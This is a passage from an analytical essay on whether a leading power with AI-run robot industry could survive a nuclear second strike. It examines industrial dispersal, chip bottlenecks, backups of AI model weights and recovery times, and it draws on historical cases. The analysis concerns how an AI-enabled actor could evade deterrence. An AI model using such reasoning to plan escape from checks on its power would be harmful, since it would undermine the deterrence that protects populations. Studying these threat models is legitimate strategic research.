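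They chose oil refineries because there were few of them, they took a long time to build, and an economy could hardly function without their products. Many industries can increase output substantially by running their plants harder, but OTA estimated that a typical refinery could gain only 4%. Imports couldn't have filled the gap either, because the attack would also have wrecked many of the ports that handled oil. The United States would have had about a third of its old refining capacity until it built new refineries.

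The government could still choose who got the remaining fuel. OTA expected rationing, with the armed forces, farms and railways served first. A leader could likewise reserve bearings or chips for factories that make more machines. This wouldn't increase the total supply, but the leader could protect its recovery by giving up consumer goods.

Substitution also meant that an economy could recover without rebuilding everything it had lost. OTA thought the United States would probably never rebuild all its refineries, because higher prices would push people towards other sources of energy. That would be harder for the Soviet Union, where OTA expected the attack to set back economic progress by many years. Some of the resources for recovery would probably have gone into underground refineries, in case of another attack. The leader would also be tempted to divert resources from recovery to protection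 against another attack.

For a much larger attack, OTA described recovery as a race between restoring production and using up what had survived, including machines that were wearing out. If production recovered too slowly, each year would be poorer than the last. The same could happen to a robot industry. In the toy economy of steelworks and machine works, capital could grow by 67% a year before allowing for wear, and a tenth of the machines wore out each year. If a shortage of bearings limited the surviving works to a twelfth of their capacity, they would add only 5.6% a year and lose up to 10%, so the industry would shrink even without another attack. The decline might be slower because idle machines wear out more slowly and managers could take bearings from them.

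The experts OTA consulted disagreed about how much repair could help. Boeing and the Defense Nuclear Agency had tested Soviet methods of protecting industrial machinery before an attack and concluded that the methods could make early repair possible. A study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency called such protection futile for factories above ground. OTA itself thought that almost no factory could survive a weapon aimed directly at it, but that protecting the key machines could save some of the less important plants nearby. It was unclear how much those plants would contribute to recovery.

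The refinery calculation concerns economies that nobody had designed to survive an attack. A leader with cheap robots could build many small refineries instead of a few big ones. But firms built big refineries for ordinary commercial reasons, and a robot industry free to grow as fast as possible would have some of the same reasons to concentrate production.

### Chip plants

Computer chips are probably the hardest thing for survivors to start making again. According to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), making them can take more than 1,000 steps, and some need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Lacking a single input can stop production, so needing many inputs is risky even when each is likely to be available. If a region had an independent 99% chance of still being able to get each of 500 chemicals after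 a strike, its chance of getting all of them would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Stocks and substitutes would improve the odds.

No country currently has the whole chip supply chain. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as important parts of it. New chip plants take years to build, and Forethought expects AI to take over software and chip design before robots take over chip production. A leading country that wanted its chip industry to survive a war would first have to build the whole chain at home and then build much of it again somewhere else.

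Chips have two advantages over petrol. They last for years, so losing the chip plants would stop the industry from growing but wouldn't stop its existing machines. They are also easy to store. If each new robot needed a kilogram of electronics, the supply for ten million robots would weigh only 10,000 tonnes. But if each robot also needed one AI chip at the $30,000 price in Shulman's example, the chips would cost $300 billion, three times the value of TSMC's plant and equipment in 2022. They would also become outdated in storage, and unless the leader protected them, a nuclear explosion's electromagnetic pulse might damage them or the electronics in the surviving factories.

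An industry could also start again with simpler technology. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, planned a lunar industry that would begin with as little as 12 tonnes of equipment. Its first locally made machines would be crude, and later generations would improve on them. It would import complete machines at first, then boxes of electronics, then only chips, and would make its own chips in the fifth generation. This would take about 20 years with continuous help from Earth. Survivors of a nuclear war would start with far more equipment, but they might have no outside supplier.

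They could also use older kinds of chip, which are easier to make. The asteroid design goes much further and controls its robots with gears, springs and cams. But an industry that relies on AI to do the work can't replace all its computing with gears. At best, it could keep the AI in a few surviving data centres and have it control simple machines by radio.

Metzger and colleagues also explain why chip production tends to concentrate. They reject the idea of a self-contained factory that copies itself, because neither industry nor nature works that way. In their proposed lunar industry, one laboratory could house all the machines that print chips and supply every other site, and it could be large enough to gain economies of scale. That is sensible where nobody expects an attack, but in a war one warhead could end chip production everywhere.

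### What a backup can restore

Designs, software and the weights of AI models (the numbers that store what a model learned in training) are the easiest parts of an industry to protect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one hard drive. Freitas and Zachary roughly estimated that their entire 100-tonne lunar factory could be described in 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. The leader could keep copies in hundreds of places for almost nothing, and a retaliator would find it very hard to destroy them all.

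AIs "killed" in a strike could return from backups, as the LessWrong reader wrote, but they would need working chips and electricity to run. If the leader lost 99% of its computers, it could run only about 1% as much AI as before until it got new chips, however many backups it had. Backups also couldn't replace destroyed power stations or steelworks.

Some knowledge isn't in any file yet. Forethought points out that chip research relies on specialised skills passed from master to apprentice, which makes it harder to collect data for training AI. Until AI systems learn those skills, only a limited number of people have them, and many of those people probably live near the plants. They would be a scarce input like the bearings, except that training a replacement can take years. Once an AI has learned their work, a backup preserves it, which gives a fully automated industry an advantage over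 a nearly automated one.

### How to test a region in advance

A leader that wanted to rely on premise 3 would need to know before a war whether any one region could rebuild by itself. The easiest way to check is with economic statistics. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* traces spending on a product through its whole supply chain and calculates what share pays for capital rather than labour. A share of 100% would mean that machines made the product, and everything that goes into it, without human work. For electronics, the share has been flat or falling slightly.

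This measures only automation, so a region could score 100% and still buy every chip from abroad. Statisticians could adapt the method to count only value from the region's own capital, but a share of money is misleading in the same way as a share of mass, because a chip plant can stop for lack of a one-dollar seal. Official tables are also too coarse to show such dependencies. Binder's calculation uses 398 industries for the whole American economy, fewer than the number of chemicals that go into some chips.

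Engineers could instead make a complete list of parts. The NASA team proposed going through a factory level by level to see whether it can assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract all the materials and mine all the minerals. The factory must also be able to move, check and repair everything. Wherever it falls short, the engineers add a machine and start again. They then check whether the factory can make enough of everything, and fast enough. This would be an enormous job for a modern region, though AI systems that already ran the factories would have most of the information.

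The most convincing test would be to stop all deliveries to a region and see whether it could build a working copy of itself. The test would have to outlast the region's stocks, because a region with enough imported parts for several copies would look fully self-sufficient until they ran out. The copy would have to include a new chip plant and the machines inside it, so the test could take years, and during that time the region would grow more slowly than it could with outside suppliers. A pass wouldn't stay valid for long, since any new robot model might contain a part from somewhere else.

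Even this would be easier than recovering from a war, because the region would begin with all its plants working. A harder version would close some of them first. The leader should let people playing the retaliator choose which ones, because closing 40% at random would imitate average damage but not deliberate targeting. The players would probably start with the plants that have no duplicate.

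## How far dispersal protects industry from a given arsenal

A retaliator with a limited number of warheads can destroy only a limited number of places. Premise 2 is that the leader can spread its industry over so many more places than the retaliator can destroy that a useful share survives.

### Counting sites

Suppose the industry stands on N sites of equal value, W warheads arrive, and each warhead destroys k sites. The surviving fraction is then

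s = 1 − Wk/N,

or zero if Wk is larger than N. If there are 10,000 sites and no two are close enough for one warhead to destroy both, 1,500 warheads leave 85% of the industry working. If there are only 2,000 sites, they leave 25%.

The reader who commented on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagined an AI that could accept losing 99% of its side. If that side were spread across 10,000 equal sites, a loss that large would take 9,900 warheads, at one warhead per site. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states together had about 9,745 warheads in their military stockpiles in January 2026.

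Equal sites are the best case for the leader, and sites in real industries are far from equal. The table shows the fraction of capacity that survives in three imaginary industries, each with 10,000 sites, if each warhead destroys one site, starting with the largest. In the uneven industry, the 100th-largest site has a tenth of the capacity of the largest (capacity is inversely proportional to the square root of rank). In the very uneven industry, it has a hundredth (capacity is inversely proportional to rank). City sizes in many countries roughly follow this second pattern.

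| Warheads that arrive | Equal sites | Uneven | Very uneven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 500 | 95% | 78% | 31% |
| 1,500 | 85% | 62% | 19% |

So s depends on the share of capacity in the W most valuable places, and the total number of sites can be a very misleading guide to s. If the owner of the very uneven industry added 90,000 sites, each smaller than the last, the share that survived 1,500 warheads would rise only from 19% to 35%.

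The Soviet Union's industry was close to the case in the last column. Weinstein (1983), in *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense*, reports that 200 complexes contained half of it. He also cites a US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimate that 1,300 warheads could destroy 70% of it.

Limiting the size of the largest sites works better than adding small ones. If no site has more than a share m of total capacity, W warheads can destroy at most W × m of it. To keep half its industry after 1,500 warheads, the leader could set m at one three-thousandth. Binder counts $34 trillion of capital for the United States, so the limit would be about $11 billion per site. A company with as much plant and equipment as TSMC had in 2022 would have to divide it among at least nine sites.

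The leader would also have to check each essential product separately, since a missing input can stop production of everything else. If only 20 plants make a part, N for that part is 20, however many factories the country has.

### Counting area

The formula so far treats k as given, but k depends on how close together the sites are. According to Weinstein, a nuclear explosion collapses most factories within 4 to 5 kilometres, where the blast raises the pressure by at least 10 pounds per square inch. A circle with a 4-kilometre radius covers about 50 square kilometres. A single warhead exploding between two factories could wreck both unless they are more than 8 kilometres apart.

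If factories stand closer together than that, k is simply the number of them in 50 square kilometres. Let a be the area that one warhead wrecks and A the area over which the N factories are evenly spread. Then k = aN/A, and the formula becomes

s = 1 − Wa/A.

Once factories are this close together, the surviving fraction no longer depends on N, so building more of them in the same region doesn't raise it. To raise it, the industry has to spread over a larger area.

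Industry has plenty of land to disperse across. If 1,500 warheads each wreck 50 square kilometres, the total is 75,000 square kilometres, about 0.8% of the land area of the United States. The LessWrong commenter's example, with 1,000 warheads and a factory on every square kilometre, gives a loss of about half a percent.

Present arsenals are not much bigger than this. Kristensen and Korda put Russia's stockpile at about 4,400 warheads and China's at about 620, up from about 600 a year earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the United States had about 1,700 warheads deployed and 1,930 in reserve.

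| Arsenal | Warheads | Area at 50 km² each | Share of the leader's land |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stockpile, against the United States | 620 | 31,000 km² | 0.3% |
| Russia's deployed warheads, against the United States | 1,718 | 86,000 km² | 0.9% |
| Russia's stockpile, against the United States | 4,400 | 220,000 km² | 2.4% |
| American deployed warheads, against China | 1,700 | 85,000 km² | 0.9% |
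| American stockpile, against China | 3,630 | 182,000 km² | 1.9% |

Most of these figures are probably too high. No country could deliver its whole stockpile. Many of Russia's warheads belong to short-range weapons, and Kristensen and Korda think China stores all but about 34 of its warheads in peacetime. A radius of 4 to 5 kilometres also fits a warhead of about a megaton, and most modern warheads are smaller. The area of blast damage grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a warhead a tenth as powerful wrecks about a fifth of the area. However, weaker blast and fire would damage many buildings outside the circle.

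A much bigger problem is that industry doesn't cover a country evenly. If American industry were spread evenly over 10% of the land, 1,500 warheads of the larger size would destroy about 8% of that industry. They would destroy 27% if it were spread over 3% of the land, roughly the area of towns and cities, and 82% if it were spread over 1%. The small percentages in the table should therefore reassure a leader only if the country's factories have been moved away from the places where factories are usually built.

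### What spreads easily and what doesn't

Solar farms are about the easiest thing to spread out, because a farm a tenth of the size costs roughly a tenth as much and needs little more than sunlight, a road and a cable. By a rough calculation, 40,000 square kilometres of solar farms would produce as much electricity as the United States now uses. An arsenal of 1,500 warheads could destroy all of them if they were built as one continuous block, but only 15% if they were built as 10,000 separate farms of 4 square kilometres each.

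Plants that process materials are much harder to divide. Chemical engineers have a rule of thumb that the cost of a plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6, partly because a tank with twice the volume needs much less than twice the steel. Ten plants of a tenth the size then cost

10 × (1/10)^0.6 ≈ 2.5

times as much as the original, and a hundred plants of a hundredth the size cost 6.3 times as much. Suppose that plants like this make up a quarter of an industry's capital. Splitting each of them into ten would raise the cost of the whole industry by about 38%, and a doubling time of one year would become almost 17 months.

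Dispersal might make robot assembly only slightly less efficient, as the LessWrong commenter expected, but it seems likely to hurt refining and smelting more. Automation would help somewhat, because companies build large plants partly to avoid staffing small ones with almost as many operators. But smaller tanks and furnaces would still have more surface area relative to their volume.

Chip plants have a different reason to be large. The machines that print the finest circuits cost well over $100 million each, and a small plant couldn't keep them busy. A leader that built fifty small chip plants would have to pay for a lot of idle machinery or accept cruder chips.

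Dispersal also increases transport, because parts that used to cross a factory floor have to travel between sites. The industry needs more vehicles and fuel to produce the same output, and it depends more on roads and railways.

Sites that share a grid or a port are not really independent. An aluminium smelter needs power day and night, because the metal in its cells begins to freeze within hours if the supply fails. If all of a country's smelters rely on a few transmission lines, losing those lines can stop them all, even if they are hundreds of kilometres apart. Jacques Gansler, a Pentagon procurement official, said at a 1976 hearing that protecting arms factories was no use without power to run the equipment, so the government had to look at the whole economy (Joint Committee on Defense Production, *Defense Industrial Base*, 1977).

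The vulnerability of transport networks is less clear. Weinstein notes that six rail transshipment points loaded 80% of the Soviet Union's empty railcars. But in the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1976), the American intelligence agencies thought that most transport equipment would survive an attack on Soviet cities, since much of it is always between them. They worried more about electricity, managers and communications. A leader could reduce its dependence on the national grid by giving each factory its own solar panels and batteries, but each factory would then need more capital.

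Dispersed industry is also hard to hide. Satellites can see a solar farm, the heat from a smelter, and the roads and power lines that lead to them. This visibility matters only if the leader has too few sites to rely on numbers alone and hopes that some will go unnoticed, because the formulas above already assume that the retaliator knows where everything is.

### German aircraft factories in 1944

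Germany carried out the largest dispersal of an industry under attack. Before the war, German planners had prepared for bombing by building new aircraft plants as groups of fairly small, separate buildings. After Allied bombers attacked the aircraft industry heavily in February 1944, the government began to break up 27 large complexes into 729 smaller plants, some in mines and tunnels.

German aircraft output rose during the bombing. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, according to *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, a reprint of the US Strategic Bombing Survey's summary reports. The air force accepted more aircraft in March 1944, just after the heaviest attacks, than in January.

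Dispersal was only one reason Germany could build so many aircraft. Germany was also switching to small fighters, which take less work than bombers, and using factories that had been running below capacity. The reported total of 39,000 aircraft may also be too high. The blog *allied bombing and german aircraft* (2015) quotes an assessment that Germany built far fewer, and that the officials in charge may have falsified the accounts.

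The same assessment lists the drawbacks of dispersal. Factories lost production while they moved their machinery, managers had to supervise more sites, and the already overloaded railways had to carry parts between them. When the railways failed, the assembly plants could no longer get the parts to finish aircraft. The German decision to bring production together again, underground, came largely after this. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the survey's judgement that the attack on transport was the decisive blow to the German economy as a whole.

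Japan waited longer to disperse and did worse. The armed forces kept demanding more aircraft, so aircraft engine manufacturers put off dispersal until bombing forced them to move. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the tunnels, railway spurs and power connections weren't ready by then. Engine production, which was already falling because of shortages of special steels, collapsed. A leader racing to expand its industry would have a similar reason to put off dispersal.

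The leader's position would be harder than Germany's in one way. The Germans could respond over months as the bombing went on, and conventional bombs often wrecked a building but left its machine tools usable. A nuclear attack could be over in a day, so the leader would have to finish dispersing before the war.

### The American programme of the 1950s

The United States tried to disperse its industry before any attack. In August 1951 President Truman's *Statement of Policy on Industrial Dispersion* (1951) set out a policy of spreading out new defence industry. The government would apply dispersal standards when it allocated scarce building materials, made emergency loans and issued certificates that gave companies a tax advantage. Time's *national affairs spread out* reported that the rule was to build 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 kilometres) from established industrial centres and other key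 plants. That distance is more than enough to stop one warhead of the size assumed above from wrecking two plants.

The obstacles were political and economic. According to Time, members of Congress from New England, the Middle Atlantic and the Great Lakes were furious about the order, because only a month before they had defeated a plan to force new defence plants into less populated areas. By the end of the decade little was left of the policy. Ptak (2015) quotes a line from a congressional hearing on civil defence for 1960: "there is no active program of dispersion". In 1976 Gansler told Congress that the government could disperse the factories it owned but hadn't forced private companies to do the same.

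Dispersing robot factories might meet less resistance, since a district would lose no factory jobs when a new plant went elsewhere, though it would still lose tax revenue and contracts.

Fast growth would also help. Truman's rules applied only to new plants, and most of the plants in an ordinary economy are old. If an industry doubles twice, three-quarters of its capital is new, and the owner can put that part wherever it likes. Suppose an industry as concentrated as the Soviet Union's grows to four times its size:

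- If it grows entirely in the old places, 1,300 warheads can still destroy about 70% of it.
- If all the new capital goes into 10,000 equal sites, well apart, 1,500 warheads can destroy about 22%. This assumes that 200 warheads are enough for the 200 old complexes, which now hold an eighth of the industry. The other 1,300 destroy 13% of the new sites, or about a tenth of the industry.

This is the best case for the claim on LessWrong that one or two doublings would put a large economy beyond the reach of nuclear weapons. Even here, "beyond the reach" is an exaggeration. The leader would have to stop building in the old places, pay the extra cost of small plants and make sure that no essential product still came from only a few plants.

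### The dispute over Soviet industry

T. K. Jones, a Boeing manager who had taken part in arms control talks with the Soviet Union, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production in November 1976 that the Soviets had put more than three-quarters of their new industry of the past decade outside large cities. He said they had placed factories 2 to 5 miles (3 to 8 kilometres) apart, which he considered enough to prevent one American warhead from destroying two. He said they had also spread out the buildings within each complex, so that destroying a Soviet complex would take eight times the explosive power needed for an American one with the same building area.

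Jones also claimed that the Soviets could protect the machines themselves. Boeing had tested such protection by packing machines in bags of metal chips, covering them with soil and exposing them to a 500-ton conventional explosion. A large grinding machine survived 200 pounds per square inch with a slight dent. A small motorcycle survived 600 pounds per square inch, and the team dug it out and drove it away. Jones concluded that well-protected machines could survive about 600 metres from a one-megaton explosion.

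If this were true of a whole industry, a would fall from 50 to about 1.1, because a circle with a radius of 600 metres covers a little over one square kilometre. The effect on s would be the same as if almost 98% of the warheads had never arrived. Jones estimated that protection against 200 to 300 pounds per square inch would cost only $2.5 to $3 billion for the whole United States.

But burying machines in soil does not protect the buildings, cables and pipes around them. It also takes days of warning, and nobody can use the machines while they are buried. An attacker can respond by detonating the weapon at a lower altitude, which, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, would only slightly reduce the area of heavy damage. OTA noted that hardening would still force the attacker to use more or larger weapons to destroy several buildings at once.

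American intelligence didn't support Jones's account of dispersal either. The CIA's memorandum, also from November 1976, found no sign that the Soviets were dispersing industry for civil defence. Over 15 years of building in new areas had not made Soviet industry significantly less vulnerable, and some important industries were becoming more concentrated. The ministries in charge disliked remote sites, where they had to build roads, housing and shops as well as factories, and they believed large plants were more efficient. The average cement plant doubled its output between 1960 and 1972.

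Some evidence supported Jones. The CIA accepted that expansion into suburbs and satellite towns had made some industry less vulnerable, and it knew of several hundred underground structures at industrial sites. It also said it could not yet confidently estimate how well the civil defence programme would work. Two years later, in 1978, it was more definite. Weinstein quotes its finding that the Soviets often built new plants next to existing ones and had filled open spaces at fuel storage sites with more tanks.

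Jones and the CIA could both have been right about where the new plants were. The Soviets were building the Kama River truck plant far from any large city, but OTA describes it as a complex the size of Manhattan that produced about a fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles. Manhattan covers about 60 square kilometres, only slightly more than one large warhead would wreck. Moving factories out of cities protects them from weapons aimed at the cities, but it barely changes the fraction of industry that survives if each new factory is enormous.

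### Ukrainian drone workshops

Ukraine's drone industry is the most recent example of an industry that grew under attack. AI Directory's *Ukraine drone startups grow into large defense industry*, citing the New York Times, counts about 500 Ukrainian drone makers, up from seven before the war. They built around four million drones in 2025, and the target for 2026 is seven million. Many of the makers began as volunteers in improvised home workshops, and OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, notes that this made it harder for Russian air strikes to destroy production.

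StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2025) reports that Russia attacks any drone workshop it can identify, but that many are in garages, barns and spare rooms. Dengi.ua's *Before They Take Off* describes a Russian claim of six long-range attacks in one week of spring 2026 on sites for assembling, storing and launching drones.

Ukraine's drone industry survived partly because it had spare capacity. Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine's Drone Economy* finds that manufacturers ran at 37% of capacity in 2024 because the country couldn't afford to buy everything they could make. When a strike destroyed one workshop, others could take over its orders. A robot industry growing as fast as possible would have no spare capacity.

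Drones are also unusually easy to make in small workshops, because much of the work is assembling parts made elsewhere. Many of those parts, including chips and motors, were imported from countries that Russia wasn't bombing, at least in the early years. Ukraine has therefore shown that a country can disperse final assembly, but it hasn't had to disperse a chip plant.

Conventional weapons do far less damage than nuclear ones, even to large factories. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian drones vs Russian defence industrial base* (2025) counts 19 successful strikes on Russia's defence industry in one 103-day phase of Ukraine's campaign, and explains why it is so hard to destroy an arms factory with drones. Western officials quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* hoped such strikes would slow Russian production, make it more expensive and force the Russians to disperse,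 but didn't expect them to stop it.

In the area formula, *a* is perhaps one building for a conventional missile. If the missile hits a workshop in Kyiv, the workshop three streets away can carry on. A large nuclear warhead would destroy both, along with every other workshop within 4 kilometres, even though Russia had not found most of them.

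## How long recovery would take and who would be ahead meanwhile

Premise 4 is that regrowth finishes before anyone exploits the loss. Suppose a strike leaves a fraction s of the leader's industry, and what is left doubles every T years. After t years the industry has grown to s × 2^(t/T) of its old size. It is back at its old size after

T × log₂(1/s)

years. The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to undo the loss, so an industry that falls to an eighth of its size needs three. With the four doubling times from the earlier estimates, regrowth takes this long:

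| Surviving fraction | Doublings | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| 10% | 3.3 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 20 months | 7 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 | 13 years | 6.6 years | 3.3 years | 13 weeks |

Binder puts the doubling time for factories in emergency use at 1.2 years, allowing for construction delays and assuming no output is consumed. At that rate, the leader would need about four years to recover if 10% of its industry survived and about eight if 1% did.

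Recovery time rises slowly with damage. Losing 99% of industry instead of 90% leaves a tenth as much but only doubles the recovery time. Dispersal still saves a lot of time. If 1,500 warheads hit an industry spread equally across 10,000 sites, 85% survives, and an industry that doubles every year regrows in about 12 weeks. If it is spread as unevenly as in the worst of the three hypothetical cases, 19% survives and regrowth takes 2.4 years.

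At the end of this time, the leader has only regained the industry it had before the war. If that industry had been doubling every year, a 90% loss would put it 3.3 years behind where it would have been without the war, and it would stay that far behind for as long as the growth lasted.

### Herman Kahn's two countries

Strategists argued about recovery times long before anyone proposed robot factories. Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made the best-known case for optimism about recovery. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) listed problems with long-term recuperation among the risks that might make a government hesitate to go to war. A government that expected to recover quickly would have one less reason to hesitate.

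In his book *On Thermonuclear War*, from the same year, Kahn divided the United States into two imaginary countries. The A country was the 50 to 100 largest cities. The B country was everything else: small cities, towns and farmland. The A country couldn't live without the B country, but Kahn thought that the B country could live without the A country, and could rebuild it in perhaps a decade. He also drew up a table of what he called "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

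| Americans killed | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so the last row describes the death of nearly everybody.

Herman Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union lost a third of its wealth in the Second World War and rebuilt in six years (Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). Regaining a lost third takes 0.58 doublings, so the Soviet recovery implies a doubling time of about ten years. A robot industry that doubled every year would make up the same proportional loss in seven months.

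Kahn also had a calculation by the economist Paul Clark, made for RAND's *Report on a Study of Non-Military Defense* (1958), a study Kahn directed. According to Hill (1987), in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*, Clark assumed that 1,500 megatons completely destroyed the 50 largest metropolitan areas, which held a third of the population and more than half of manufacturing capacity. He estimated that output would be 56% of its pre-attack level after one year. After ten years it would be 89% if the country kept putting new capital into consumer goods, and 128% if it held consumption flat for the first five years.

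Even on the better of Clark's two paths, output takes nine years to rise from 56% to 128%, a doubling time of about seven and a half years. Robot industry would therefore speed up Kahn's recovery a great deal. It would also fill a gap in the B country's workforce. OTA noted in 1979 that rural people would be more likely to survive a large attack than people from cities and suburbs, so the survivors would lack some key industrial skills. If AI systems already had those skills, the B country could restore the systems from a backup.

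The biggest change is to Kahn's table, in which recovery time rises roughly in line with deaths. That was reasonable in 1960, when a bomb that killed a city's workers also wrecked its factories and left fewer people to rebuild them. Once machines do the work, recovery time no longer has to rise with deaths. A war might kill 80 million people but leave most factories standing, and production could recover within a year or two, long before the population did.

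Kahn's conclusion had some support among economists. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected privation after a nuclear war but found nothing in the historical record to justify pessimism about eventual recovery. After the Second World War, European countries on the losing side took less than five years on average to regain their prewar income per head. However, they had outside help, which survivors of a nuclear war might not have.

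### Feeding the survivors

Kahn's argument requires the B country to produce more than it needs for itself. Winter (1963), in *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War*, studied when a damaged economy could do so. The economy must feed its workers and their families, replace the capital that wears out, and meet fixed claims such as national defence. Whatever is left over can go into new capital. In a simple version of Winter's model, which Hill sets out, there is a critical amount of capital, K*, at which nothing is left over:

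L × f(K*/L) = cL + dK* + R,

where L is the number of workers, f is what each produces with a given amount of capital, c is what each needs to live on, d is the rate at which capital wears out, and R is here the fixed claims. An economy with more capital than K* recovers. One with less shrinks, unless it has enough food in storage to live on while it rebuilds its capital to K*. Winter called this a race between reconstruction and the depletion of the stores.

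In this model people both produce and consume. In a fully automated economy they only consume. Let g be the growth rate of the industry if nobody consumed anything (after replacing worn-out capital), and let C be the yearly cost of keeping people alive, together with any fixed claims. The critical level is then simply

K* = C/g.

Suppose the leader had 100 units of capital before the war, its industry can double every year (so g is 0.69), and C is 5 units a year. K* is then 7.2 units. For a country with $34 trillion of capital and 340 million people, C would be $5,000 per person per year, enough for little more than food and basic shelter.

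- If 10% survives, the industry starts above the critical level but close to it. It has 6.9 units a year to spend, and people need 5 of them. Regrowth takes 5.1 years instead of 3.3.
- If 5% survives, the industry can't support the population and shrinks. With a year's supplies in storage it could put everything into growth for that year, reach 10 units, and then take the same 5.1 years, or about six in total.

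A larger industry would remove this problem. If the leader's industry had doubled four more times before the war while its population stayed the same, C would be about 0.3% of its capital a year, and K* would be less than 0.5%. The leader could then feed everyone and still grow even if only 1% of its capital survived. It would be most exposed to Winter's race early on, before its industry was very large relative to its population.

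### The wrong mix of capital

Winter warned that this simple model would probably make recovery look too easy, because the surviving capacity would not be in the right proportions. Donald Bear and Clark studied this problem at RAND in 1960. Hill reports that they assumed an attack that destroyed the 80 leading manufacturing cities and 56% of the country's productive capacity, then compared what each of 23 manufacturing sectors could still make with what the survivors would want. Thirteen sectors fell short. Demand for instruments was almost twice what the remaining factories could supply, and demand for non-electrical machinery exceeded supply by 56%. Textile mills had twice the capacity needed. Because the destroyed cities had held a large part of the metalworking industry, the survivors would have too few of the machines used to make other machines.

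An attacker could deliberately make the imbalance worse. Hill reviews a late-1960s SRI study by Goen and colleagues in which petroleum refining easily survived a large attack on American cities and industry, but seven more weapons made it a bottleneck. Pearsall, who modelled attacks on single industries for the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1968, also found that such attacks could be designed to block recovery, but believed that survivors could work around the damage with substitutes, other suppliers, more labour and well-chosen investment.

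Nobody has modelled how long a robot industry would take to recover from a nuclear war, but the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers a similar peacetime problem. Binder asks how quickly today's American economy, which makes too little machinery and metal to grow at full speed, could shift to the fastest-growing mix of production once machines could do all the work.

His simplest model resembles Kahn's two countries, with the ordinary economy as the B country. The ordinary economy sends a fixed share of its output to a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If the share is 13% of GDP, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in around five years. If the share is 0.1%, doubling still takes only about 12 years, because the fast-growing sector soon outgrows the help it started with.

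The full model covers 71 industries. At each moment, a planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and which kinds of capital to build, without letting consumption fall below today's level. Whether the planner ultimately wants electricity or shoes, the quickest way to get a lot of either is to build up the fastest-growing mix of capital first and switch production over at the end. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem.

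Machinery and metals double within months, since the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important sectors, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder therefore uses them to measure the growth of the whole economy. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each size, before construction delays.

| Size of utilities | Factories as used now | Emergency use, around the clock |
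|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

The first doubling is much slower than the third, which takes 1.5 or 1.1 years. An economy that started with the right mix would reach eight times its size in about 3.9 or 2.9 years, so starting with the wrong mix adds nearly four years or about two.

Binder finds that converting shops, offices and houses into something more useful would save a few months at most, even if builders could recover an unrealistically large part of their value. Most of the surplus is housing, which is no use for building factories, and people are using much of the rest. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't help either, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. So while machinery is the bottleneck, leaving a fair share of output for a war's survivors would hardly delay recovery.

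Binder's model, however, starts with an intact economy that has all its power stations, continuing foreign trade, and today's capital in every sector. It also assumes mature automation from the first day, which may make it too fast. But it may be too slow because it uses present-day proportions, and the economy will probably have shifted towards machinery by the time full automation arrives.

The two to four years are therefore only a rough guide to how long a strike would set the leader back. If the leader's industry had already reached the fastest-growing mix and the strike destroyed the same fraction of everything, the surviving industry would still have that mix and would lose no time. If the retaliator aimed at power stations and machine works, the surviving industry could lose more time than Binder's peacetime economy does. Utilities would be a natural target because they take the longest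 to expand in his model.

### Clearing, building and organising

The regrowth formula measures recovery time from the last warhead's explosion and assumes that the surviving factories are already running. One of OTA's main findings was that conditions would keep getting worse for some time after a nuclear war ended. The surviving fraction of industry would continue to fall unless people acted quickly. OTA expected that after a large attack on the Soviet Union, more industry would be available for recovery if people put out small fires and protected exposed machines from rust.

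Robots could do this work in places too radioactive for people. OTA expected the Soviet government to restart production early in contaminated areas and accept some harm to public health. The leader could largely avoid that choice. It could also leave the worst ruins alone and build elsewhere, since its factories wouldn't need to be near workers' homes. But the robots would need electricity, roads and communications, and the strike might leave them without any of these for weeks or months.

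Construction adds delay. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if new buildings and equipment take an average of 0.3 to 0.5 years to come into use, the first doubling of utilities in emergency use takes about four years instead of 2.4. With a half-year wait and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3. The two-week column in the regrowth table would make sense only if robots could build whole factories in days.

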